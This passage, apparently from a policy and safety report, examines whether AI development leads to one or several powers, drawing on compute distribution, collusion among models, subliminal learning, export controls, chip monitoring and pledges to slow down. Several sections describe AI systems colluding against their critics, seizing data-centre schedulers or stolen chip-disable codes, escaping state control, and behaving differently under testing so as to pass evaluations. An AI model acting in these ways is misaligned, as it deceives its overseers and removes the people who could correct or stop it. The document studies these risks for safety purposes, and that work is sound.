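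None of these experiments put models in a prisoner's dilemma against a known copy. There is fairly good evidence that models share errors and some evidence that they share values, but how far similarity would make them cooperate is largely theoretical.

### Where the likeness comes from

Models learn from much of the same text. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is why the models' values converge, but they did not test it. Parikh found suggestive evidence in models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Even before fine-tuning, these models ranked the most popular answer first among the main candidates in 56% to 68% of categories.

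Common training methods then strengthen the tendency. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good responses, produced the largest shift towards the popular answers. In one version of the open model OLMo, the share of answers that matched the most popular one rose from 23% to 54% at this stage and changed little in later stages.

Models also learn from each other's outputs, which can carry preferences that nobody can see in the text. This effect is called subliminal learning. In the experiments that revealed it, researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student often came to prefer cats too.

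*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. Feng and colleagues dispute this. Student models trained on about 26,000 number lists with the most restricted form of LoRA named the cat as their favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when they used far more data. They conclude that restricting how much a model can change, which developers often do to prevent side effects from fine-tuning, can make hidden preferences spread more easily.

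A student model picks up its teacher's hidden preferences most strongly when both start from the same base model, and only weakly otherwise. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that each model represents a preference in its own way, so the traces a preference leaves in the numbers a teacher generates have much less effect on a model that represents it differently. A start-up that builds on the leading developer's open model and trains it on that developer's outputs could therefore inherit hidden preferences along with useful skills. A laboratory with its own base model is better protected, but not completely, because ordinary written answers can carry faint traces that influence models from other families.

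### Drexler's case for diversity

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can prevent collusion by design, even among superintelligent systems that nobody trusts. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes that several AI systems compete to suggest plans, others look for flaws, and people choose between the results. He lists conditions that make collusion easy and opposite conditions that make it hard. He thinks developers can create the conditions that make it hard, and often have practical reasons to do so.

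| Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Have several systems propose answers |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Let any single critic raise the alarm |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Train proposers and critics for competing goals |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Connect only systems that need to exchange information |
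| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can't see | Use fixed models that keep no memory between problems |
| All systems understand the situation | Systems lack this knowledge | Teach each system only what its task requires |

Having many AI critics protects people only if the critics are different enough to choose separately. If each of ten critics had an independent 80% chance of going along with a deception, all ten would do so only about 11% of the time. But if the critics were ten copies of one model, they might all make the same choice, and the chance of all ten going along could stay near 80%.

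Pessimists about alignment reply that very capable systems with different goals could still make a deal that leaves people out. Two systems might stay enemies if their goals were exact opposites, but current training methods are far too imprecise to produce such goals. Pessimists also consider it dangerous to build systems to catch each other lying, because such systems have to become good at reasoning about minds and deception. They would rather build one system that has a narrow technical purpose and never reasons about minds.

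They concede that weaker AI systems might fail to cooperate, but ask what people could do with those systems before stronger ones arrive. Drexler proposes using them to strengthen the world's defences. Some would look for ways an attacker could seize power or cause destruction, and others would work out how to block those attacks before they happened. Whether this is enough depends partly on how long people have and whether defence can keep up with attack.

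Drexler's case is most convincing for systems that answer one question at a time. A system with no memory and no way to contact the others has little chance to form an alliance, however intelligent it is. His case is weaker for AI agents that work for days, remember what happened and exchange messages, since these features remove several of his safeguards. The same features make agents useful, so developers may not want to give them up. Diversity is also hard to guarantee, because models from different companies already tend to make the same mistakes.

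### What people could vary

The easiest way to make AI systems differ is to give them different instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably made responses more varied, but this variety may be shallow. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit instead of just a fruit, they gave 12 different answers instead of 4, though 44% of the responses were "durian".

Developers can also change the later stages of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek made two models from the same base, and their most common answers differed in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories. One was among the most unusual models in the census. However, much of the gap came from randomness rather than real differences in values or reasoning, and it narrowed when both models gave only their most likely answers.

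Using a different base model changes a system more deeply but costs much more. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which score another model's responses during training. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion, or closeness to others. The difference remained even when both were trained on the same human preferences in the same way. This supports the earlier worry that companies adapting a single public base model might all inherit its aims.

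Regulators could require developers of critical systems to use an AI auditor built on a different base model. They would also need to measure how similar the two systems' mistakes are, because models with different brand names may still fail in the same ways. Goel and colleagues ask developers to publish their models' answers to each test question, not just overall scores, so that outsiders can make this comparison. Regulators could also restrict training on a rival's outputs, though violations would be difficult to detect.

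How much people should want AI systems to differ depends on the kind of difference. Systems that make different errors are better at checking each other, whether or not they are aligned. Differences in values help people only in some cases. If all the systems were aligned, such differences could only add causes of conflict. If all were misaligned, the differences might give one system a reason to expose another, or they might make conflict between the systems worse.

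The main drawback of diversity is that an alignment method may not carry over from one system to another, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede. In a small example from Christian and colleagues, the same data and fine-tuning produced different values in different base models. A developer that had checked its method only on Llama would have been wrong about Gemma. Every new design needs its own tests, and a safety team that divides its time evenly among five designs can give each only a fifth of its attention. Developers in a close race are unlikely to accept this drawback voluntarily.

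A cheaper option is to use one well-studied design for most work and different systems only as auditors. But an auditor has to be capable enough to find a strong system's mistakes, and the most capable models make the most similar mistakes.

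## How does the distribution of computing power affect the balance among AI systems?

All AI systems run on chips, however differently developers train them. Compute is their closest equivalent to military strength, because it determines how many copies of a system can run, how fast they think and how quickly they improve.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If one copy needs eight chips, a developer that has just trained a model on 100,000 chips can use them to run 12,500 copies. It could also run fewer copies faster, or use some of the chips for experiments that lead to a better model.

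Calculating speed is only a rough guide to how many copies of an AI agent can run, because running them also takes a lot of memory and fast connections between chips. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while calculating speed grew only 2.6 times. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on this research, Nvidia's GB300 chip can in theory do eight times as much of this work as the older H200. In a test with one model, the GB300 did about half as much as Epoch had calculated. A country with mostly older chips may therefore be able to run fewer copies than one would expect from its share of calculating speed.

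### From compute to the chance of winning

The earlier formula for a conflict between two AI systems is an example of a contest success function, which turns each side's resources into its chance of winning. With any number of sides, the chance for side *i* is:

***C*<sub>i</sub><sup>*m*</sup> / (*C*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + *C*<sub>2</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + … + *C*<sub>n</sub><sup>*m*</sup>)**

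As before, *m* measures how decisive an advantage in compute is. If two sides split the world's compute 60/40, the side with more wins 60% of the time when *m* is 1, 69% when *m* is 2 and 88% when *m* is 5. If *m* were 0, compute would make no difference.

Alliances can change these chances a great deal. Suppose A holds 40% of the compute, and B and C hold 30% each.

| A's chance of winning | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 5 |
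|---|---|---|---|
| B and C fight separately | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| B and C pool their compute | 40% | 31% | 12% |

When *m* is 1, an alliance between B and C makes no difference to A. When *m* is 5, A is the favourite if B and C compete separately, but will probably lose if they unite. If poor coordination reduced the allies' combined strength by a third, however, they would only equal A.

C could also join A. Suppose *m* is 5 and the two winners then fight each other with the compute they started with. If C sides with B, it has an 88% chance of defeating A and then an even chance against B, so it wins both fights 44% of the time. If C sides with A, they almost certainly defeat B, but C then loses to A about four times in five. C therefore does better by joining B, the weaker of the two, unless A can make a binding promise to spare it. Reliable promises between AI powers could thus help a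 leader break up an alliance against it.

### What makes an advantage decisive

Nobody has measured *m* for AI systems. It would probably be high if a war consisted of many separate clashes, because luck would average out. A side with a 60% chance of winning each of 25 independent clashes has an 85% chance of winning most of them, which corresponds to an *m* of about 4. *m* would be low if one lucky discovery could settle the war, or if the weaker side had nuclear weapons that the stronger side's compute could not stop.

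The formula also assumes that only relative compute matters, so doubling everyone's compute doesn't change the balance. But in cybersecurity, as explained earlier, the advantage can shift from attackers to defenders when both sides invest more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find the same pattern in a simple model of ground invasions.

The attacker's advantage can grow before it shrinks. Suppose a computer system has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender are equally likely to find each one. The attacker gets in if it finds any flaw the defender missed.

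| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 10% |

At first, extra searching for software flaws mostly helps the attacker find a way in, but later the defender has repaired almost all of them. If AI powers reach that later stage, one with much less compute than the leader might be safe. But they would first have to pass through a dangerous middle period, and new software would keep adding flaws.

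Making attacks a little harder may not help either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attackers have a moderate one, because they then need expensive forces to deter attacks and any wars are large. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and less costly. Even so, people could lose everything in a quick war between AI powers.

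Deaths from war show no clear long-run trend. Some writers take comfort from this because it might mean that new technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defence. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that these deaths don't measure the balance, since an overwhelming attacker might kill very few people because its victims surrender.

### Who holds the chips?

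Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, the latest date for which it gives a breakdown by owner, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI computing power sold to date, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The total sold was about 20 million H100-equivalents, meaning it had the same peak calculating speed as about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips.

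The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise China's share to 8–10%. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems.

Counting by location gives a similar result. Epoch finds that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The American share is rising. *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that uses Epoch's data, puts it at 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026.

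The leading AI developers use less than half of the world's compute. The rest goes to smaller developers and to other uses, such as choosing what people see on social media. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with an imaginary war in which each developer's systems fight alone, using all the compute the developer had in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Chance of winning, *m* = 1 | Chance of winning, *m* = 5 |
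|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% | 55% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% | 34% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% | 8% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% | 3% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% | 0.3% |

If the other four united against OpenAI's systems, OpenAI's chance of winning at *m* = 5 would fall from 55% to about 1%. The result is also very sensitive to the compute estimates. If Google DeepMind's compute were at the top of its range, its chance of winning the five-way war would rise from 34% to 85%. AI powers that knew as little about each other's compute as Epoch does could easily disagree about who would win, which is one way bargaining fails.

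Chip production is even more concentrated than ownership. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of all AI compute, and Epoch AI attributes much of the rest to Google and Amazon. Epoch AI also reports Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Only a few factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and manufacturing equipment. A country that can stop those suppliers from selling could hold back its rivals without owning many chips itself.

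### Owning, hosting and controlling

The company that owns a chip may not be the one that decides how it is used. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as almost certainly the three largest AI cloud companies, and two of them supply most of Anthropic's compute. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. The chips may also be in a different country from the company that uses them. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* cites a report that the Chinese company ByteDance uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner.

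A developer may not control the chips that run its own models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company sells access to a developer's model, the developer may be unable to use the chips running it for research instead.

These distinctions matter most in a crisis. A cloud company can cut off a customer, and a government can seize the data centres on its territory. If the American government did so, it would control most of the world's AI compute, no matter how many companies had owned it before.

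An AI system might also take control of chips that its owner legally holds. If it took over the software that assigns work in a data centre, the owner's legal rights would help only as long as people could still enter the building or cut the power. A system that did this across all of Google's data centres would control about a quarter of the world's compute, including chips that Google rents to its competitors. Spreading chips over many hosts with different software would reduce what an AI system could gain from one break-in, but it would also give people more places to find and shut down in an emergency.

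### Could a leader outgrow everyone else?

If a leader's computing power grew faster than everyone else's for long enough, the leader would have so much that no alliance could resist it, and it might never need to fight.

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch gives a simple example in which two developers use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year, while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

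That case assumes that the leaders keep growing faster, but a lead could also cause faster growth. Suppose A starts with 60 units of compute and B with 40. Each side uses its AI systems to design chips and build factories, so its growth rate is proportional to its compute. In the first year A grows by 60%, to 96 units, and B grows by 40%, to 56 units. In the second year A grows by 96% and B by 56%. If this continues, A's share of the compute rises from 60% to 89% in four years. With *m* at 2, A's chance of winning a war rises from 69% to more than 98%. If both sides had grown by the same percentage each year, A's share would have stayed at 60%.

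The second case depends on AI systems doing much of the work of expanding the economy. Forethought expects AI that can replace human researchers to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and probably explosive industrial growth. Such growth would still need land, energy and machines, and a leader that relies on imports can't grow faster than its suppliers allow.

Today's developers face a similar limit. Epoch estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the top developers use most of the world's compute, they can keep quadrupling their own compute only if total spending more than doubles every year. Epoch thinks this could happen only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth, which is already a premise of the argument for outgrowing.

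More compute doesn't guarantee a long technical lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. But a rival that copies a model still needs chips to run it, so a leader with more chips could outgrow rivals whose models are just as good.

The others might also attack before they are outgrown. In the example, B's chance of winning a war falls from 31% at the start to less than 2% four years later. As in the earlier land dispute, a shift that large could lead B to attack early, unless A gave B a lasting stake in A's growth or hid how fast A was growing.

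### Export controls

American export controls deny chips to China, which makes a single AI power more likely if the AI systems in the United States and allied countries would act as one. If those systems would oppose each other, the controls remove some possible rivals but still leave several.

The American government has both relaxed and tightened its controls in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling certain chips to China with case-by-case review. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount shipped to American customers. At that limit, China would get only a third of the chips of that type shipped to the two countries.

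A rule that took effect on 19 November covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives such companies more than a set amount of compute. The limit applies to the combined compute of linked data centres, so a cloud company can't avoid it by splitting the work between buildings. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s, which is less than 0.05% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

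Export controls would make several rival powers more likely if they led China to build a chip industry that nobody could cut off, and there are signs of this. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese products will take nearly 90% of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. But Epoch expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year, and perhaps only about 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. So for the next few years, export controls will probably do more to preserve the American lead than to create an independent rival.

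### Public compute

Governments can buy chips for universities, small companies or their own agencies. This makes a future with several AI powers more likely if the recipients train their own systems and can keep running them when a large cloud company or another government objects. Forethought recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power.

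*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems, finds that companies' share of computing performance rose rapidly while the shares of governments and universities fell. Reversing this would be expensive. The 200,000 chips in Colossus cost $7 billion in March 2025, or $35,000 each. At that price, one million H100s would cost $35 billion and give a government about 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that the world's total tripled in 2025. If it tripled again the next year, the government's share would fall below 2%.

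Public compute would favour a single power if a government used it for one national project and brought private developers into it. It would add no independent power if the government rented the chips from Amazon or Google, or if everyone who used them ran copies of the same misaligned model.

### Limits on cluster size

Barnett describes a system in which states would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, and track new chips as they leave the factory. They would also restrict research that lets developers train powerful models with less compute. Barnett's aim is to keep open the option of restraining AI, not to influence how many AI powers there are.

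A limit that binds everyone favours several powers, because the leader has to stop while the others catch up. Limited compute could also protect a developer that has fallen behind by slowing the leader's attack, as in the timing model. But if one developer secretly breaks the limit, its lead grows while rivals that obey it stay where they are. A weakly enforced limit could therefore be more likely to produce a single power than no limit at all.

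The limit would also need frequent tightening. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model now needs 100 times as much compute as the rules allow. Developers could train it within the rules after about four years at the slow end of that range, or after less than 14 months at the fast end. They might do so sooner by linking many small clusters, each legal on its own.

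Moving chips into monitored data centres also makes them easier to seize. If several governments guarded the data centres and each could shut down its own, several powers could survive. If one authority ran them all, whoever took control of that authority, human or AI, would hold most of the world's compute.

### Checking how chips are used

Inspectors or devices attached to chips could check whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an old one. If all sides can check each other, this favours several powers remaining over a single dominant one, because no side has to race or attack out of fear that a rival is secretly pulling ahead.

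Chips are easiest to check while they are in a few large data centres. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to let rivals inspect military sites, and that somebody may learn to fool the monitoring devices. As a last resort, states could switch their chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the benefits of their existing AI systems.

Chip monitoring would favour a single power if one country or company controlled it. For example, if the monitoring devices could also disable chips remotely, whoever held the codes, including an AI system that had stolen them, could shut down everyone else's chips. Devices that only report how a chip is used would avoid this danger, but governments would then need another way to stop violators.

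A dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. The largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive, so no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to watch even small clusters, since a few chips can run a model that took 100,000 chips to train.

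## Can companies and governments bind themselves in advance?

Precommitments such as shared inspections and limits on the size of computing clusters work only if governments still respect them once cheating becomes tempting. The same is true of promises between companies to slow down.

### What makes a promise credible

Others will believe a promise if they can see whether its maker keeps it and if the maker would lose more than it gained by breaking it, even under competitive pressure. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" fails the first condition because nobody can say what would count as breaking it. Others could much more easily check a promise not to start a large training run before a named auditor approves it.

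Suppose a developer would gain *g* by breaking a promise, others would notice with probability *q*, and they would then impose a penalty *c*. The developer does better by keeping its word if:

***q* × *c* > *g***

Suppose a developer would gain 10 by breaking a promise and lose 30 if caught. The promise holds as long as the chance of detection is above one third. If the gain rises to 40 as powerful AI gets closer, a penalty of 30 is too small even when detection is certain. Promises about AI may therefore fail when they matter most. The penalty must also come before cheating gives the developer a decisive advantage, because after that the developer can refuse to accept it.

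A state can strengthen a promise by putting something valuable where others can reach it. For example, it could build a third of its data centres in neutral countries that would switch them off if it broke an agreement.

### Promises that combine powers

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and came close to building AGI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. If OpenAI kept this promise, two leading developers would work together, and their lead over everyone else would probably grow. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and had the right values, and the charter set no penalty for breaking the promise. If OpenAI wrongly judged a rival's system to be aligned, it would be adding its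 staff and compute to a misaligned project.

States could promise to do their most advanced research together. Rendall and colleagues compare such proposals with the American plans of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and expect some of the same obstacles. The Soviet Union rejected those plans, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

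A treaty with shared monitoring is less drastic. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The research limits in his plan would be harder to verify than limits on missiles. Barnett suggests interviewing the fairly small number of researchers who can advance the best systems, but interviews would be far less effective once AI systems did the research.

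Such a treaty, like monitored data centres, leaves several powers in place only if no single authority can shut down everyone's chips. Barnett thinks an agreement could start with the United States and China, each bringing in its allies. It would be harder to reach and to keep if advanced AI spread to more countries. If each state has an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all comply is about 90% with two states and 60% with ten.

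### Promises that keep powers apart

A leader could guarantee others access to its best AI systems. The guarantee is weak if they reach those systems through the leader's data centres, because the leader can cut them off in a dispute. It is much stronger if the leader hands over the trained model and enough chips to run it. But then the leader gives up most of its advantage, and if the model is misaligned, every recipient has a dangerous copy.

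Developers could also agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until all of them meet some condition. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Under their proposal, developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman were worried about losing control of AI rather than about the number of AI powers, but a shared limit would also stop the leader from pulling away. Such a limit would require a reliable measure of capability, and Barnett notes that nobody yet knows how to tell whether a system is capable enough to start catastrophically dangerous AI development on its own.

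### Deterrence by sabotage

A threat can also be a precommitment. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. States watch each other's AI projects, and if one state appears to be making a bid for dominance, the others sabotage its project, starting with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if necessary, escalating to physical attacks on its data centres. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to seek dominance, so several powers survive.

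Suppose a state, like the leader in the earlier attack example, makes a bid only if its chance of success is above 60%. If rivals have a 50% chance of noticing the bid and their sabotage works 60% of the time, they stop it 30% of the time. The state then has a 70% chance of success and goes ahead. If rivals notice 80% of the time, they stop the bid 48% of the time, so the state's chance of success falls to 52% and it holds back. Unreliable sabotage can therefore deter a bid if rivals are likely enough to notice it.

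Critics doubt that rivals would recognise a bid for dominance or dare to stop it. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, a training run for a dangerous AI system may look like any other. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They add that either country might take that risk if the rival's systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But by then, sabotage might be too late.

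It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme or only delay it. Once a model exists, its owner can keep copies in many places. Defenders of the strategy can reply that even a delay would give rivals time to catch up, and that the rivals could repeat the attack.

The threat of sabotage could itself start a war. A state that fears sabotage will hide and better protect its data centres, which makes its rivals more suspicious and less sure that they can wait. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. These measures would reduce the harm from a strike but wouldn't prevent false alarms.

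Barnett thinks a treaty also needs credible deterrence. He accepts that leaders may be unwilling to use force against a violator, but he expects leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development to be worried enough to enforce the rules. His expectation seems more plausible for sanctions than for an attack on a nuclear power.

Deterrence between states also works only while states control their AI systems. Sabotage might stop the training of a misaligned system, but threats against a government would do little to deter a system that had already escaped that government's control.

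### How slowing down changes the gaps

Slowing down can lengthen or shorten the leader's head start, depending on who slows and how. Suppose developer A is two months ahead of developer B and, as in an earlier example, attack takes three months longer than defence. A developer more than three months ahead would then be the only survivor.

| What the developers do | Resulting lead | Who survives |
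|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | A by 2 months | Both |
| Both work at half speed | A by 4 months | Only A |
| Both wait three months before using a new model to build the next | A by 2 months | Both |
| Both stop at a set level until six weeks after A reaches it | A by half a month | Both |
| A alone pauses for six weeks | A by half a month | Both |
| B alone pauses for six weeks | A by 3.5 months | Only A |
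| A alone pauses for six months | B by 4 months | Only B |

Working at half speed lengthens the lead because B has the same work left but takes twice as long to do it. A coordinated slowdown could therefore produce a single power without anyone intending it. The danger is smaller if people use the extra time to prepare. In this example, B would survive if its developer shortened its defence time by more than a month.

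A fixed waiting period leaves A's lead over B unchanged as long as B is less than one generation of models behind. A shared ceiling shortens the lead, because B keeps working while A waits. But A may use the time to buy chips or do research for its next model, and so could move ahead quickly once the ceiling lifts.

A developer that pauses alone lets those behind it catch up and those ahead of it get further ahead. The leader can pause without falling behind only for as long as its lead lasts. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that this is a reason for the United States to race, since a large lead would let it spend some of that time on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes both that China would not attack first and that the American government would use its lead for safety.

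A conditional promise to pause together puts a developer at less of a disadvantage than pausing alone. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model fails. The other developers would then pause related work too, and all would resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. Developers would keep roughly the same leads over one another, but the scheme relies on good tests. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so a misaligned system might pass.

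### Have companies kept their promises?

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The original promise did not bind Anthropic under competition because the company could rewrite its own rules. Under the new condition, Anthropic would pause only when doing so would do relatively little harm to its competitive position. If two equally advanced developers both followed this rule, neither would pause, however dangerous their systems were.

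That July, employees of several leading developers described the same pressure in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", writing that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down later, but didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. The letter's text appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post that gives the number of signatories as 1,224.

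Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement to give consumers less. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

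Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) explains why a pact to slow innovation is legally risky. The law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks competitors may test models together and share information about threats. But agreeing to slow innovation is close to what antitrust law most clearly forbids, because rivals would no longer decide separately how fast to advance. American law may therefore discourage the promises that competitive pressure makes necessary. Amodei foresaw this problem and asked the government to mediate the companies' talks, or at least allow them.

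The government instead chose a voluntary agreement, the White House accord of 29 September, in which companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed with officials on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by that January date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

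Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so these promises are easier to verify than most. But the accord sets no legal penalty for breaking them, and none of the announced milestones limits how fast a company can improve its models.

### Amodei's second proposal

Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. He wants developers at or near the frontier to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Regulators could extend the wait, and could block training or release if a model's safeguards didn't match its capabilities.

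Anthropic also acted alone. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its security and safety work isn't ready. It is also testing a 14-day period in which it won't use a newly trained frontier model for research on making the next generation more capable. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay.

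This is some evidence that a developer will slow down without a binding promise, even after removing an earlier one. However, it is hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay, and the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that the company had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November. Future delays may be harder because Anthropic now has public shareholders. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing on 19 November.

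Anthropic tries to compete at the frontier while setting an example on safety, which some critics think makes the race worse. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that this approach encourages others to race as well, and that a company could set the same example from second place. Amodei defends the approach by saying that good practices spread. He says that when new employees cite a particular safety practice as their reason for choosing Anthropic, the companies they turned down become more interested in it. Thezvi accepts that this happens but considers Anthropic's own standards far too low.

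David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. If he is right, a law meant to slow the race could also reduce the number of developers. Amodei's principles partly address this by applying only to companies at or near the frontier, but a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still have to pay those costs before it had a leading company's income.

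Voluntary promises can still be useful if they let companies test a practice before a legislature requires it. Anthropic's 14-day trial may show whether a longer compulsory wait is workable. But Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws or real enforcement. Pledges by a few American companies also don't bind other developers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, although few of them were near the frontier.

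### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

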